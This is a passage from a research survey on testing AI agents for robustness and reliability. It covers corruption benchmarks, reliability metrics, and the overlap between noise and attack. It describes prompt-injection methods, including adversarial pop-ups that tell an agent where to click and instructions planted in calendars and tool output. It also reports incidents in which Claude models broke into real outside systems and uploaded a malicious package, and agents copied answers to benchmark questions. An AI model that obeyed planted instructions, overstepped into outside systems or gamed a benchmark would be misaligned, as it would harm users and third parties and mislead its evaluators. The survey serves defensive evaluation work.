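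On either threshold, the drops for marks, subtitles, accidental touches and network errors are too small to interpret. The drop for marks amounts to about three tasks. Minimised windows and the extra program fall between the two thresholds, and only pop-ups, resolution changes and the locked screen are clearly harmful. All nine corruptions lowered the score, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because all nine comparisons use the same clean run. A lucky clean run would inflate every drop at once. (The leaderboard's similar score suggests that this run was not especially lucky.)

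A small drop in score doesn't show that an agent is robust, either. UI-TARS-1.5-7B fails about three quarters of the tasks even without corruption, and a corruption can't lower its score on those. If the tasks it completes are mostly offline, losing the network will barely lower its score.

### Three failure patterns and a proposed remedy

Sun and colleagues examined how UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed in individual episodes. Visual disturbances led to misplaced clicks. The agent clicked on a pop-up although the button it needed was clearly visible, and it missed its targets on screens with marks or subtitles. Since marks and subtitles lowered its score so little, those misses were probably rare or easy to correct.

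Unexpected operations distracted the agent from its task. In one episode, a stray click opened the Help menu while the agent was creating a Python file, and the agent continued in that menu as though the file already existed. In another, the windows disappeared and the agent attributed this to its own previous action. The agent also failed to notice faults present from the start, and kept trying to work without a network connection or at a login screen. These are selected examples from one model, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurs.

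Their remedy, AgentHijack-Agent, first retrains the model by reinforcement learning, in which attempts that succeed become more likely and attempts that fail become less likely. The method is a version of group relative policy optimisation. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, with a penalty for badly formatted answers. The training signal is

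$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The training program subtracts the group's average reward, $\mu$, from the attempt's own reward and divides the result by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in four succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets a signal of +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58.

If all four attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent would learn nothing, so the training program replaces one failure with a stored success from an earlier attempt at that task, a technique taken from Lu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues add a random visual disturbance to each attempt, so the agent practises the same task on differently corrupted screens. One drawback is that an attempt can fall below the group's average because its screen was harder, even if the agent acted equally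 well.

The other part of the remedy is an "onlooker", a second copy of the retrained model. After each step, it compares the screenshots from before and after and briefly describes what changed. The model performing the task receives these descriptions along with its earlier screenshots, which should make a stray click easier to recognise. Before the task begins, the onlooker also checks the screen against a list of known faults and requests that the environment be restored if it finds one.

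### What the remedy's gain measures

The remedy raises the mean corrupted score by 4.2 points, from 18.13% to 22.34%. But it also raises the clean score by 3.6 points, from 24.21% to 27.80%. The loss under corruption therefore shrinks only from 6.1 to 5.5 points, and most of the gain comes from the agent being better at the tasks in general.

The gains are also uneven, at 11.2 points with pop-ups, 9.7 with the locked screen, and an average of 2.4 on the other seven corruptions. That average is smaller than the gain on clean tasks, so the improved agent loses slightly more to these seven corruptions than the original did.

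The gain on the locked screen depends on knowing the test in advance. The onlooker's instructions list two faults to look for, a login screen and a lost network connection, and these are the benchmark's only two starting faults. After a warning, the agent continues in a repaired environment. This design is sensible for a product whose common faults are known, but the gain doesn't show that the onlooker would notice an unfamiliar fault.

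The retraining overlaps with the test even more. Sun and colleagues trained AgentHijack-Agent on 128 tasks from the benchmark, using the same family of visual disturbances that they later tested. The training covered five of the nine corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich, by contrast, discouraged training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and its photographs were not in the classifiers' training data.

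The way the tasks were chosen could make the overlap of 128 out of 369 tasks more serious than it looks. Sun and colleagues say they followed Lu and colleagues, who gave UI-TARS-1.5 sixteen attempts at every OSWorld task and kept the 128 that it completed at least once. If Sun and colleagues used the same filter, the model had failed all sixteen attempts at each of the other 241 tasks. Nearly all of its score, before and after training, could then come from tasks in the training set.

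Lu and colleagues trained the same base model on undisturbed tasks and raised its clean score by 6.4 points, so practising the tasks can produce a gain of this size without any corrupted screens. They also found strong improvement on tasks like those in training but little on other tasks. To isolate the benefit of corrupted screens, Sun and colleagues would need to train two agents on the same tasks, one with disturbances and one without, and test both on new tasks. Their published comparison removes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't separate the effect of corrupted screens from the effect of practice.

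The pop-up result is the best evidence that training on corrupted screens helped, because the gain is about three times as large as on clean tasks. The gain also persisted when Sun and colleagues changed the pop-up's text. However, the benefit may be limited to pop-ups. Agents also trained on shrunken screenshots, but their score for resolution changes rose by only 0.8 points.

### Another meaning of adversarial robustness

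Sun and colleagues contrast corruption robustness with adversarial robustness, which they define, following earlier work on risky computer tasks, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in\mathcal{D}'}\Big[\mathcal{R}\big(s_T = y' \;\big|\; x',\, (\mathcal{S},\mathcal{O},\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}'$ contains only high-risk tasks, with no disturbance added, and the average measures whether the agent complies with them. If $y'$ is the harmful outcome specified in the task, a high value would be a bad result.

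A definition closer to the one for classifiers would let an adversary choose a corruption separately for each task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{c \in C}\, \mathcal{R}\big(s_T = y \;\big|\; x,\, (c(\mathcal{S}),\, c(\mathcal{O}),\, \mathcal{A},\, c(\mathcal{T}))\big)\Big]$$

For UI-TARS-1.5-7B and the nine default corruptions, this value is at most 10.28%, the score with pop-ups, but the published averages aren't enough to determine how much lower it is. AgentHijack therefore measures average performance under nine settings, and its comparison with "adversarial robustness" isn't evidence of how the agent would perform against an attacker.

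### How current agents compare

The models in AgentHijack are far behind current ones. On Yutori's leaderboard of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completes 86.0% of the OSWorld tasks and Claude Opus 5 completes 83.4%, with up to 100 steps per task. Xie and colleagues put human success on the original tasks at about 72%. (The leaderboard uses a corrected version of the benchmark from July 2025.)

AgentHijack's clean scores for general-purpose models also look unrepresentative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 4.23% there but 27.1% on the leaderboard with a 15-step limit, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores higher in AgentHijack (10.99%) than on the leaderboard (4.4%). Differences in prompts, software and task versions could all contribute. Claude's drop from 4% to 2% under corruption amounts to a few tasks, so it is very weak evidence of how well Claude handles disturbances.

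General models of that period may have done so badly from screenshots alone because they had trouble locating the right place to click. In Yang and colleagues' test of single steps, GPT-4o named the right action 90.56% of the time but found the right place on the screen only 3.21% of the time. Chen and colleagues saw the same weakness in live apps. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 80.26% of the undisturbed tasks when it could read button positions from the app's code, and 45.33% when it had to locate the buttons visually.

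Current agents have mostly overcome this problem. The OSWorld team released a harder successor in June 2026. *OSWorld2.0*, the paper introducing it, reports that agents rarely have trouble with basic screen control. They more often lose track of requirements, miss information that arrives partway through a task or skip checking their work. According to Epoch AI, the new benchmark has 108 long tasks with about 27 checkpoints each. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Steel.dev lists a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a modified version of the tasks, 41.7% of which it completed in full.

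Neither AgentHijack nor D-GARA reports results for any of these agents, and their clean scores don't show how well they would handle corruptions. More accurate clicking should help with marks and subtitles, which did little measurable harm even to UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Accidental touches and minimised windows would be a more useful test, because the agent has to notice a change partway through a task, which current agents still find difficult. Agents that complete most OSWorld tasks also have more successes to lose, including on long tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-7B seldom finished, so a corruption that barely affected the older model could have a larger effect on them.

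## The view that agents need fault injection and reliability measures

Some researchers want to measure an agent's repeatability, its recovery from faults and the severity of its failures, as well as its average success rate. For example, an agent might correctly handle 90% of the refund requests an airline receives. If it always fails on the same kinds of request, the airline can send those to its staff, but if it fails at random, the airline can't safely leave any request to it. An average success rate, with or without corruptions, doesn't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't show whether the agent recovered from a fault or never encountered one, or whether a failure misfiled a document or deleted a database.

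The proposed tests and measures for agents borrow from two older practices, safety engineering and chaos engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power assess how often a system fails separately from how much harm a failure does. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Chaos engineering is the practice of breaking running software on purpose to check that it copes. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces it to tools that Netflix used to cause failures in its own live systems. The agent tests use the same method, fault injection, but in test environments, where a program makes some of the agent's tool calls time out or return errors.

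### Success on every run

A customer-service agent meets the same request many times, so its operator needs to know whether it gets the request right every time. The measure $\text{pass}^k$ is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent runs of a task. If the agent succeeds on task $t$ with probability $p_t$, its average over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

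An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a $\text{pass}^8$ of $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. Another agent might always complete nine tasks out of ten and never complete the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but its $\text{pass}^8$ is 0.9. The pass@k measure, which counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, reverses the ranking. At $k=8$, the first agent scores almost 100% and the second scores 90%.

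Gupta credits $\text{pass}^k$ to τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, where agents that succeeded in 60% of single runs could drop to 25% over repeated ones. The measure combines ability with repeatability, so it is also low for an agent that fails every time. Rabanser and colleagues isolate repeatability with a score they call outcome consistency. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs, the score is

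$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1. (The formula in the preprint gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. Readers noticed the mistake, and the final version corrects it.)

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues presented the final version at ICML in 2026. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table uses data from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* and gives the range across 15 agents, with both benchmarks combined.

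| Dimension | Metric | What it compares | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Action mix | How often each type of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Action order | The sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Use of time, money and computation | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without injected errors | 0.81–1.00 |
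| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed and original formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded and original instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence and outcome, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
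| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Mildness of the violations that did occur | 0.39–0.88 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. The two benchmarks are GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code, and a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24. Each benchmark uses a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and a loop in which to act, and a different scaffold could change the results.

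The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. Across the 15 agents, it ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy improved greatly.

Part of that contrast comes from how they built the score. The least accurate agent already scores 0.92 for robustness and 0.72 for consistency, so these two parts have little room to rise. Predictability had more room, and it is almost twice as high for the top-ranked agent (0.84) as for the least accurate one (0.43). In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also grant that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They doubt it will, because they expect the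 step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

Separate metrics are justified whatever the overall score, because an agent can be robust but inconsistent. One of the fifteen agents in the tracker, with 50.3% accuracy, has the highest robustness (0.99) and the lowest outcome consistency (0.55). Faults, new formats and rewordings barely change how many tasks it completes, but it often completes a task in one run and fails it in the next. A suite that reported only average success under perturbation would make this agent look the steadiest.

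### Faults, formats and wording

All three robustness metrics have the same form. With $\text{Acc}_0$ for accuracy under normal conditions and $\text{Acc}_{\text{pert}}$ for accuracy under the perturbation,

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{pert}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

This measure is one minus the relative degradation, capped at 1. Its mean over the 15 agents is 0.97 for faults, 0.95 for changes in environment format and 0.86 for reworded prompts.

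The fault test interferes with 20% of calls, mostly through timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors and lost connections. According to the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, so only about 2% of all calls would reach the agent as errors. In an episode with ten calls, the agent would have about a one in five chance of seeing any error. Eight of the 15 agents score 1.00 on faults. If the experiments ran this code, those scores are weak evidence that agents recover well, because in most episodes the agent would have seen no errors.

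The environment test changes the format of information but not its meaning. In the airline tasks, the field "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM. The test program translates the agent's calls back into the original format before running them, so the tasks remain solvable.

For the prompt test, GPT-4o wrote five casual rewordings of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but struggle with reworded tasks. This contrast would be less surprising if few technical failures reached the agents. Rewording lowered performance more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, while a slight misreading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

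The rewordings aren't always neutral, either. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording names France and Paris, which the agent would otherwise have to work out. A rewording that lost a detail would make the task harder and might make it unsolvable. GPT-4o was instructed to keep all the information, but the automatic filter removed only stray formatting and texts shorter than ten characters.

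### What the capped ratio hides

With $h$ and $r$ again as the shares of tasks that go from success to failure and from failure to success, the ratio before the cap is

$$1 - \frac{h-r}{\text{Acc}_0}$$

If $r$ is larger than $h$, the cap sets the score to 1. Suppose an agent's accuracy rises from 40% to 60% when dates appear in a different format. The agent is very sensitive to the format, yet it scores 1.00, the same as an agent that the change doesn't affect, because the metric only measures drops in accuracy.

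The cap also makes chance variation look like fragility. If a perturbation has no effect on an agent, chance might still produce a ratio of 0.9 in half of all experiments and 1.1 in the other half. The average ratio would be 1 without the cap but 0.95 with it. This difference is larger when there are fewer successes, because the ratio then varies more.

An agent with low clean accuracy can still get a high robustness score. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives this older model an accuracy of 20.5% on the airline tasks and a robustness of 0.98. Its *GPT-5.2* page gives an accuracy of 60.3% and a robustness of 0.92. When instructions are reworded, GPT-5.2 still succeeds in about 53% of runs. Claude 3 Haiku scores 1.00 for rewording, which means its accuracy didn't fall below 20.5%. Because the score is capped at 1.00, it doesn't show whether accuracy rose.

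The published percentages also fit three runs of each airline task, or 78 in total, rather than the five runs per task that the paper describes. Claude 3 Haiku would then have succeeded 16 times under normal conditions, and its environment score of 0.938 would reflect a drop to 15 successes. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.919 on the same test, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* page. That score fits a drop from 62 successes to 57. Although the two scores are similar, a single run changes Claude 3 Haiku's by 0.06 and GPT-5.5's by less than 0.02.

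Rabanser and colleagues want their measure of robustness to be independent of ability, and using a ratio partly achieves this. They also ask developers to report reliability "alongside accuracy, not instead of it", which prevents the worst misreading. Publishing the uncapped ratio and the number of successes would prevent most of the others.

### Attacks and safety stay outside the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of scope and use perturbations to represent natural variation and incidental faults. The group explains its reasoning further in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), written for NIST. NIST had asked about attacks, deliberately planted backdoors, and harm from agents that nobody has tampered with. The group expected most other responses to cover the first two, and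 argues that existing security frameworks don't fully address the third. It asks NIST to evaluate reliability alongside security against attackers.

Researchers proposed the same division of labour for image classifiers, and for the same reason. Five rewordings from GPT-4o are little evidence of what someone searching for a damaging phrase would find. The division isn't perfectly clean, because one safety rule for the airline tasks is that the agent must not give in to false claims of authority or threats to complain, which a dishonest customer might use to attack it.

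For safety, GPT-4o reads the record of each run, lists any broken rules and grades their severity. A violation has a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and only the worst one in a task counts. The safety score is

$$1 - (\text{share of tasks with a violation}) \times (\text{mean weight of those violations})$$

Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of the airline tasks, with a mean weight of 0.70, so its safety score is 0.55.

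Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall average because good results elsewhere could hide rare but severe failures. For example, the agent in the tracker that broke rules most often complied in only 67% of tasks, but its safety score is 0.77. Its overall reliability is 0.69, so including safety as a fourth equal part would raise its overall score to 0.71.

The separate score is still an average, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits the worst kind in 1% of tasks both score 0.99. Few operators would consider the two agents equally safe if the minor violation is a small accounting error and the severe one is a deleted database.

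### Repetition, rewording and faults together

The Princeton study varies one condition at a time. ReliabilityBench combines them in what Gupta calls a reliability surface:

$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\text{pass}^k \text{ on task } \tau \text{ at rewording level } \varepsilon \text{ and fault level } \lambda\big]$$

A surface of this kind could reveal combinations of problems that are worse than each problem alone, such as when an agent can handle a vague request or a failed call but not both in one episode. Success depends on the final state of a simulated database, so the agent may take any sequence of actions that produces the correct state.

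Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs per setting. The paper is dated January 2025, which is probably a mistake for January 2026. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at the stronger of two rewording levels. These percentages match 155 and 141 successes in 160 episodes each, half of which also had injected faults. GPT-4o's success rate at the stronger rewording level was 88.8%.

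The experiment also measured recovery directly. An agent built on ReAct, a design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). One built on Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler retry logic helped, but the gap of 13.5 points has a standard error of almost 9, so it could easily be chance. The claim that refusals for too many requests do the most damage is similarly uncertain. Agents succeeded in 93.8% of episodes with only this fault and 96.3% with a mixture of faults, a difference of two episodes in 80.

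Some injected faults may also make a task impossible to solve. About 30% of the faults in the mixture are outdated data or changed data formats, which Gupta classifies as errors that a retry cannot fix. An agent that has to book the cheapest flight from an outdated price list may have no way to find the right answer, and its failure would then be weak evidence about its ability to recover.

### Damage that no success rate includes

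Errors in the test environment can distort a success rate or cause harm that the rate does not measure. The Princeton group found that its agents could reach the GAIA answers in a stored file and on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Copying an answer raises an agent's accuracy without making it better at the task. The group blocked access to both sources before the final version.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a more harmful mistake. In four cases, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were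 real. The success rate on such an exercise measures how often the agent reaches its goal, so damage to an outside company doesn't lower it, and a break-in at the wrong target might even count as a success.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use security tests of this kind to show that one incident can involve several failures. An agent can find a way out of the test environment, continue when it should stop, and affect systems it has no permission to touch, while the people running the test supervise the environment too weakly. Fixing only the model would leave the other problems in place. They also warn against estimating failure rates from incident reports, which rarely record how many tasks or tool calls ran without incident.

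### The reply that these measures extend corruption suites

A defender of corruption suites can accept nearly all of this. The three Princeton ratios are scores on a small corruption suite, since each requires a stated set of disturbances and an average over tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this suite covers a limited part of what agents encounter and omits, for example, changes between versions of a tool's interface. It also lacks the pop-ups and stray clicks that AgentHijack includes.

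AgentHijack would also be better if it ran every task several times under each corruption, which would give a $\text{pass}^k$ for each corruption and help separate real drops from luck. This would be hard to do because eight runs of its 3,321 corrupted tasks would take 26,568 episodes for a single agent.

A harder disagreement is over what a reliability claim must include. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Pan and colleagues hold that anyone who claims an AI system is reliable must likewise define failure, specify the operating conditions and document the evidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that nobody can yet list what an agent will encounter on the open web, and offer their metrics as a practical start.

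Corruption suites have the same gap, because their averages should weight each disturbance by how often it occurs. Rabanser and colleagues inject faults into 20% of calls, and Gupta's medium setting is 17.5%. A company whose tools fail once in a thousand calls can use either test to compare agents, but to forecast its own failures it would need records of what goes wrong in its systems and how errors accumulate over the steps of a task.

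## The view that noise and attack cannot be separated for agents

A company can use its records to estimate how often its tools fail by accident, but not how often somebody will plant a false result in one. An accident and an attack can also reach an agent as the same kind of text, so some researchers test for both together. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) aim to measure robustness to random and adversarial disturbances in a single framework.

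### One channel for instructions and data

Training fixes an image classifier's task, and nothing in a photograph can change it, though a sign that reads "pelican" may lead to a wrong label. An agent built on a language model receives its task as text, and it also reads emails, web pages and tool results as text. The model has to distinguish its user's instructions from the rest.

Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker's instructions sit inside content that the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a tool result. Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

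Any channel that carries accidental noise can also carry a planted instruction. Suppose an agent planning someone's week finds a calendar entry reading "move Friday's payment to the new account". It could be an old note meant for a colleague or an invitation sent by a fraudster. The agent sees the same words in either case, and would make the same mistake by moving the money.

An agent can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction it finds in data, because some are useful. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program may expect it to follow the setup steps in the program's files. AgentDyn, a benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test safeguards, includes helpful instructions from third parties for this reason.

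### Pop-ups as attacks and as interruptions

Pop-up windows have been used both as an adversarial attack and as a common corruption. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) designed pop-ups to attack agents. AgentHijack later reused their code for the pop-up in its corruption suite.

Zhang and colleagues' standard pop-up contains a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click at the window's exact position and a fake "OK" button. They drew it on the screen whenever there was room. Agents using five models, all now old, clicked on it in 86% of the steps where it appeared across two sets of tasks. The table shows how GPT-4-Turbo, working from screenshots, responded to different versions of the pop-up on 50 easy OSWorld tasks.

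| Pop-up | Steps with a click on it (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 |
| Blank window | 2.4 | 16 |
| Standard attack | 93.3 | 2 |
| Standard attack at half the size | 87.4 | 2 |
| Summary replaced by a guess at the request | 53.9 | 10 |
| Summary replaced by a virus alert | 90.0 | 2 |
| "Click here" instead of an exact position | 11.3 | 14 |

Almost all the damage came from the text. With a blank window, the agent completed one fewer task out of 50, which could be chance. An attacker who had to guess the user's request also got far fewer clicks than one who knew it.

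Placement also matters. In D-GARA, the agent could answer a dialog and carry on. In Zhang and colleagues' software, clicking on the pop-up had no effect, and the window could return at every step. A tester who calls both "a pop-up" and compares the scores is comparing performance on quite different obstacles.

An attack aimed at people can also count as a corruption for an agent. Fake virus alerts have long been used to deceive people, and an agent may meet one on a website. Nobody chose that alert to make the agent fail, so it fits the definition of a corruption. GPT-4-Turbo clicked on such an alert almost as often as on the pop-up tailored to its task, although the test alert still included an instruction with the exact position to click, which a real one would not usually have. In the web tasks, GPT-4o clicked on the same alert at only 1.1% of steps.

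Telling GPT-4-Turbo to ignore pop-ups did not help, and its click rate was 95.9%. Telling it to also ignore on-screen instructions to click lowered the rate to 52.0%, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such a rule could make an agent ignore instructions it needs.

### Noise tuned against a reference agent

AgentNoiseBench deliberately mixes common corruptions with adversarial perturbations. Wang and colleagues, of the Chinese company Meituan and two universities, used records of real conversations between users and agents to look for kinds of noise that were both common and harmful. They chose five that come from users and five that come from tools.

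In one published example, an airline passenger asks how many suitcases a reservation includes. The passenger may be vague, contradictory or repetitive, drift to the subject of in-flight meals, or probe for a way around the fees. The reservation system may return an error, leave out fields, give wrong facts or bury the answer in irrelevant data. It may also add a misleading remark, such as a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags for free. Either a careless employee or someone trying to get free baggage could have written that note.

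The logs supplied only the types of noise. To write the actual text, Wang and colleagues used a language model as a generator $\mathcal{G}$. It takes a user's message or a tool's result $x$ and rewrites it according to a written prompt $\theta$. They chose the prompt by solving

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\, \mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}\big(\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) = 1$$

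Here $A_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference agent, OpenAI's o3, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ measures how much its performance falls. The indicator $\mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}$ equals 1 if the agent can still complete the task correctly. Wang and colleagues repeatedly revised the prompt to make o3 do worse, while keeping the tasks solvable and without changing the generator's parameters. They then froze the prompt and used it for all 24 models they tested.

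The resulting score is not an average over ordinary conditions, because the tuning favours wordings that do damage. It isn't a worst case for each model either, because the tuning looked only for o3's weaknesses. Suppose there are just three possible prompts, with these success rates:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
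| Tested model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The tuning selects prompt 2, which hurts the reference agent most. The tested model's published score is then 0.6, which is above its average and twice its lowest score. The model looks more robust than the reference agent, although it is worse both on average and in the worst case. In general, a model's score on the frozen prompt is an upper bound on its lowest score, but it can be above or below the model's average.

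Even for o3, the score doesn't measure the full worst case, because the same prompt must be used for every message and the search may have missed a more harmful one. Wang and colleagues expect that noise that disrupts a highly capable agent will also be hard for other agents.

The next table gives results for six of the models on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. All but GPT-4.1 used extended reasoning. Losses are relative to the clean score.

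| Model | Clean | Tool noise | User noise | Loss, tool (%) | Loss, user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 36 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 25 | 11 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 22 | 11 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 47 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 46 | 11 |

Tool noise did more harm than user noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can use general knowledge to repair a muddled request but not to replace a missing tool result. They also found that reasoning models often treated noise as meaningful and reasoned from it. An agent that does this would be misled by the baggage note whether its author was careless or dishonest, which supports the view that the two families share a mechanism.

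Wang and colleagues tuned the noise to hurt o3, yet on τ²-bench o3 had the smallest relative loss of all the models under both kinds of noise. Either o3 was so robust that even noise aimed at it did little, or the tuning had little effect, which would make the benchmark closer to an ordinary corruption suite than its design suggests. Testing the same models with the generator's untuned prompt would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published tables cover only the tuned version.

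Some of the noise may also break the solvability rule. In the published example of wrong facts, the reservation system returns three bags in first class for a passenger who has one bag in economy. The agent cannot know the right answer unless it can check another source. The example of missing fields is fairer because the result still includes the number of bags.

The breakdown by noise type in the February 2026 preprint looks unreliable. For all 16 models in the airline results, the score under misleading tool output is within 0.1 percentage points of the score under ambiguous requests. Two separate experiments would almost never produce such similar scores, so one column probably contains a copying error.

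### How often planted instructions succeed

Prompt injection tests include an explicit attacker. *AgentDojo* (2024), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. An agent works with simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings or team messages to complete a user's request. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could put it, such as the body of an email.

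As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, a program then checks the final state to see whether, for example, money has moved. AgentDojo also gives the agent the malicious goals as ordinary requests. This serves as a solvability check for the attacker's goals, because failing to transfer money isn't evidence of resistance if the agent can't transfer money at all.

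The latest figures for leading models come from other tests and vary widely with the setting. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection but 97.13% robust to indirect injection, in which the attack arrives through outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded almost 300 times as often as direct ones (2.87% compared with 0.01%).

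Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Safeguards around the model can matter more than the model itself. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that when Opus 4.8 operated a web browser, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

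Repeated attempts can turn a low attack success rate into a high one. For the earlier Opus 4.6 in a graphical environment, VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The single-attempt figure is an average over attacks, like a corruption score, while the 200-attempt figure is closer to a worst case because the attacker needs only one success. Allowing more attempts can therefore move a test from the average-case measure used for common corruptions towards the worst-case measure used for adversarial perturbations, even if the attacks stay the same.

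These attempts can't have been independent with equal chances of success, because ten such attempts at 17.8% each would succeed at least once 86% of the time. Some situations were probably much harder to attack than others, or many attempts were nearly the same. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

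The value of a zero score also depends on the strength of the attacks used. The security company PromptArmor says that its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in saying so because it sells security services, but a single success is enough to show that the earlier zeros did not mean the model was immune.

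### False evidence without an instruction

An attacker can mislead an agent with false information, without giving it an instruction. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, ran more than 11,000 tests in which tools returned false information. In one kind of test, some of the passages an agent retrieved to judge a claim were false. In the other, the agent followed references from paper to paper, and fake papers led it in a loop. Errors in a real database could have similar effects.

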